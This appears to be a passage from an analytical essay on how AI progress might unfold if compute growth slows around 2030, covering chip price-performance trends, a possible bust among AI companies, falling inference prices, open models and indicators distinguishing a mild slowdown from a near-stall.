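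These results average 1.27x and 1.18x a year, so the 1.2x row in the table is a reasonable pessimistic case.

Nesov's reply relies on the long-run trend. People have often predicted the end of Moore's law, but engineers kept finding other ways to improve price-performance. He suggests that advanced packaging may now be one of them, since it can lower the cost per transistor of the parts of a data centre outside the chips. Chip research also takes many years to reach products, so the 2030s could still benefit from money spent during the boom. Phone makers would also keep funding some chip research.

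Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling around 2011, yet Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x per year since 2023. But some of that improvement came from one-time gains, such as the move to 8-bit numbers.

In 2023, Constantin expected chipmakers to stop shrinking transistors by about 2030, because heat makes very small silicon switches flip at random and light cannot print features much smaller than its wavelength. She thought chipmakers could instead stack transistors in layers, which might make chips ten times denser by 2030 and perhaps ten times denser again in the 2030s. A tenfold gain in ten years is 1.26x a year, about as fast as density has been improving. But stacked layers are hard to cool, and chipmakers have not shown that they can keep adding them cheaply.

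Her article also shows the risk of treating a physical limit as a forecast. She calculated that slow memory could prevent training compute from growing more than threefold by 2030. But by 2025, training Grok 4 had used about 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4, helped by faster memory and engineering methods that moved less data.

A forecast from the discussion of Nesov's essay breaks the trend into parts. Density has improved by about 1.25x a year and chip design by 1.1x. If density growth slows to between 1.1x and 1.2x a year, computing power per square millimetre would grow about 1.25x a year. Cheaper manufacturing might add 5% a year. The forecast reached 1.4x only by also assuming a fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margins disappeared, but Nesov's estimate of those margins implies a much smaller gain. Without the fourfold gain, the rate is about 1.3x a year, or 14-fold over ten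 years, which seems a better central estimate for flat spending than 1.4x.

### A shake-out among AI companies

Nesov expected a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 to leave many AI developers and AI cloud companies bankrupt or irrelevant. Spending would fall, then grow again from a lower level, as investment in technology did after the dot-com bust.

The fall in spending alone would have a limited effect on compute growth. If spending halved in 2031 and price-performance improved 1.4x a year, after about two years companies would again be buying as much computing power as in 2030. At 1.2x a year, it would take nearly four years. Returning to the 1.55x path by 2040 would be harder, because spending would have to grow about 21% a year from 2031.

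In 2025 Nesov also suggested that if AI didn't get much better, the winning AI companies might each end up earning about $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do from products that are mildly useful to everyone. Such a company could afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings and power, which would be enough for about 5 GW. Later projects could reuse the buildings, so the same budget would buy up to 43% more hardware.

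Nesov's revenue figure now looks low. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The industry that survived a bust could therefore be much larger than he imagined, although companies that had borrowed in the expectation of even faster growth could still fail.

The European think tank Centre for Future Generations tells a similar story in its *Plateau* scenario. A leading company trains a model with five times as much compute as any before it and gets only modest gains. AI shares collapse, start-ups close or turn to consulting, and the biggest companies survive on their existing customers. Within about a year, investors cautiously return to companies that solve practical problems. By 2029, cheap open models have put AI into ordinary use.

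The story has progress levelling off by late 2026, which is too early, and its recovery within a year is optimistic after a boom of this size. Its account of which companies survive is more plausible. Google, for example, can pay for AI from its other businesses, while a small cloud company with debts and a few AI customers cannot.

### Chips and data centres after a bust

Most of the data centres would keep running, possibly under new owners. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the building cost over five years and ignores interest, it needs

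$38 billion / 5 + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion a year

to recover everything. Once the money is spent, though, any revenue above $0.9 billion is better than switching off. Rents could fall by almost 90% before that happened. A buyer who paid a fifth of the original cost in a bankruptcy sale would need only about $2.4 billion a year.

A bust could make computing very cheap for a few years. Universities and new companies might then be able to afford experiments that only leading developers can run now. That would partly make up for the fall in new investment, although nobody knows how much.

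Chips lose their value faster than the fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com boom did. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, a dollar buys 5.4 times as much computing power after five years, so old chips soon become expensive to run relative to the computing power they provide. At 1.2x a year, a dollar buys only 2.5 times as much, and owners have less reason to replace their chips. Slower improvement would preserve the value of existing data centres but reduce Nvidia's sales. Buildings and grid connections would stay useful much longer than the chips at either rate.

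### Open models and profits

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. If the leading closed models improved more slowly, open ones might catch up and force prices down.

Open models were already close to the leading models before the present price cuts. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trailed them by a year or less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap nearly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025.

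Being a year behind would matter much less after a slowdown. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer one year behind has a twelfth of the leader's effective compute. If effective compute only doubled each year, that developer would have half, and many customers would not pay extra for the better model. Open developers would therefore become more competitive without working any faster. They would still need someone to pay for their training runs, though, and a company might stop releasing models for free when its own profits came under pressure.

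Some of this pressure was visible in 2026. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that one index of token prices had fallen 54% since May and another 48% since February. Companies were switching to cheaper open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices. For two months in a row, American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp used more tokens without spending more. Ramp's economist said that billions of dollars could move between providers within a month when a new model came out.

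Part of the fall in prices has a harmless explanation. AI agents reread the same text many times during long jobs, and providers charge less for text they have stored, so the average price drops even if no list price changes. Two months is also a short period for judging a trend.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading AI companies less than people claim, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. Lower prices would help them keep customers, but not necessarily profits, since they would be selling the same ability for less. They would maintain their revenue only if customers used much more AI or paid for better models, and a slowdown would leave them with fewer improved models to sell.

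### The falling price of using AI

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question.

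How fast prices fall varies a lot between tasks. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7x to 10x a year on games and 16x to 19x on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of only 3.2x a year on one mathematics competition. The fall also slows over time, from 75x a year when models first reach a score to 4.7x a year two years later, perhaps because competition soon removes the high price a company can charge at first.

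Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, estimates a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence*. For models of equal ability, the list price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

Most of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu averages across the whole market and leaves out discounts. A customer with one well-defined job can switch to the cheapest model that does it, so the faster rate is closer to that customer's experience. Zhu also says the data on completed tasks cover too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate.

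Epoch AI attributes the fall partly to developers training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and writing more efficient software to run them. Better chips also help, but at 1.4x a year they explain only a small part of a 13-fold fall. The rest depends on discoveries that could slow down. A small model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent, however good the model it imitates. Epoch also thinks that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained by imitation, because these models are less reliable on unfamiliar work.

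In a slowdown, developers would also have fewer new abilities to copy into small models, because large models would not be getting much better. Investors may be subsidizing today's prices, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, and a bust would end those subsidies.

The choice of rate makes a large difference over several years. Epoch imagines an AI that could initially build the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. The table shows what that job would cost five years later.

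| Fall in price per year | Source of the rate | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 13x | Roodman and Bye's average | $0.13 |
| 4.7x | Roodman and Bye's rate for abilities two years old | $22 |
| 1.7x | Zhu's market average | $3,900 |
| 1.4x | Better chips alone | $9,300 |

The first row is not credible as a forecast because the fall slows with age. The second row is possible for work that a computer can check. For other work, a person has to check the result. If that took a specialist two days at $500 a day, the job would cost at least $1,000, however low token prices fell.

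### What AI would do, and what it would still do badly

Existing AI systems would continue to spread even if they stopped improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that medical AI that matches doctors in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use. Regulators have to approve it, and hospitals have to fit it into their work. Small and medium-sized companies, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the staff and equipment to adopt AI quickly. In 2035, many workplaces could therefore still be adopting capabilities that AI had in 2030.

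Work that a computer can check is likely to be the most heavily automated. 80,000 Hours expects AI to become superhuman at programming and mathematics within a couple of years. After that, falling prices would matter more than further gains in ability, because they would let customers afford thousands of attempts at a problem.

Even complete success there might leave most jobs in place. Suppose coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes it ten times as fast. The engineer's total working time falls from 1 to

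0.5 + 0.5 / 10 = 0.55

so the engineer gets 1.8 times as much done. Deciding what to build and agreeing on it with other people would take up 91% of the time that remained.

Long, loosely defined projects are harder to learn. It can take months to find out whether a business strategy worked, and few records show all the decisions behind it. The newest models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

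How much this would change in the 2030s depends on how fast compute grows and whether time horizons keep growing at their recent, faster rate. To show the range, the table assumes, for illustration, that AI in 2030 can complete half of one-week projects in ordinary work. It applies the proportional rule, in which halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time needed for each doubling of the horizon.

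| Compute growth in the 2030s | Longest project in 2040, based on doublings every 7 months during the scale-up | Longest project in 2040, based on doublings every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| 1.4x | 4 months | 5 years |
| 1.55x | 10 months | 30 years |

The choice of column changes the result more than the choice between 1.4x and 1.55x growth. If the recent pace came from a one-time gain in reinforcement learning, AI in 2040 might still need a person to run any project longer than a few months. If it reflects a lasting improvement in methods, AI could run multi-year projects by then even with 1.4x growth. The rule could also overestimate progress in both columns, because it comes from programming tasks with checkable answers.

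### The medium and long scenarios

Todd's medium scenario fits the more favourable parts of the table. In it, AI is close to automating programming when progress starts to slow around 2029, and an automated coder arrives in the early 2030s. The coder might then speed up research enough to produce AI that beats human experts at almost everything about a year later. Otherwise, that step could take three to ten years. If the automated coder arrived in 2032, AI that beats human experts would follow somewhere between 2033 and 2042.

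In the long scenario, AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but cannot do the extended, loosely defined work that new growth or faster science would require. Companies automate a great deal, yet the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. People remain the bottleneck in most projects. The economy is too small to supply the compute that existing methods would need to do the loosely defined work, so progress depends on finding a new method.

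The OECD's slower scenarios, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, describe AI's weaknesses in more detail but stop at 2030. In "progress stalls", AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up, needs detailed instructions and loses track of longer work. In "progress slows", it is a useful assistant that remembers relevant facts and corrects some of its mistakes. It still can't reliably learn new skills, and it handles physical work only in controlled places such as factories.

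AI has already gone beyond the first description in some fields, since public models can complete programming tasks that take people more than a day. The second description is a more useful starting point for the 2030s. The OECD attributes that slowdown to a combination of causes that could easily continue after 2030, including reasoning methods that work poorly outside mathematics and programming, and investors who see lower returns.

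It compares "progress stalls" with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Flying still became cheaper and far more common after that, and AI could spread in the same way. It compares "progress slows" with the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found many between the 1940s and 1960s, then fewer as the existing methods ran out of easy discoveries. This comparison suits the long scenario better, because more money would not restore the old pace until someone found a different way to search.

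### Telling a mild slowdown from a near-stall

In a mild slowdown, compute grows 1.4x to 1.55x a year, leading companies can still pay for better models, and an automated coder could still realistically arrive within the decade. In a near-stall, compute grows 1.2x a year or less, companies compete mainly on price, and businesses that use AI benefit more than those that develop it.

The figures for compute, chips and time horizons in the next table follow from the growth rates above. The rows on spending, prices and open models are conjecture.

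| Observation, 2031 to 2033 | Mild slowdown | Near-stall |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | Recovers by 2033 after any fall | Still falling, or flat at a lower level |
| Computing power per dollar, over two years | Up 1.7x to 2x | Up 1.4x or less |
| Compute of the largest training run, over two years | Up 2x to 2.4x | Up 1.4x or less |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Falls several-fold a year | Falls little faster than the price of computing power |
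| Time for horizons to double | 11 to 29 months | 27 months or more |
| Open models | Clearly behind the best closed ones | Nearly equal for most customers |

Falling share prices and bankruptcies in 2031 would not distinguish between the two, because Nesov expected them even on a path that averaged 1.55x a year. The change in spending by 2033 would be more informative. The table shows price-performance over two years because that is about one chip generation.

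Time horizons are a weak test of compute growth because they also depend on methods, which is why the two columns of projects differ so much. A doubling time of 28 months could result from 1.2x compute growth with the methods of 2026, or from 1.4x growth after the recent speed-up had ended. Time horizons would also lag compute by a year or two, so the price and quantity of new chips would be an earlier indicator.

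If time horizons on ordinary work kept doubling every few months while purchases of computing power barely grew, neither picture would fit, and AI research would no longer depend on the compute scale-up. Open models catching up with the leaders would be easier to misread. It could happen because the leaders had stalled or because cheap second-hand hardware had made training affordable, and only the second would mean that AI was still improving.
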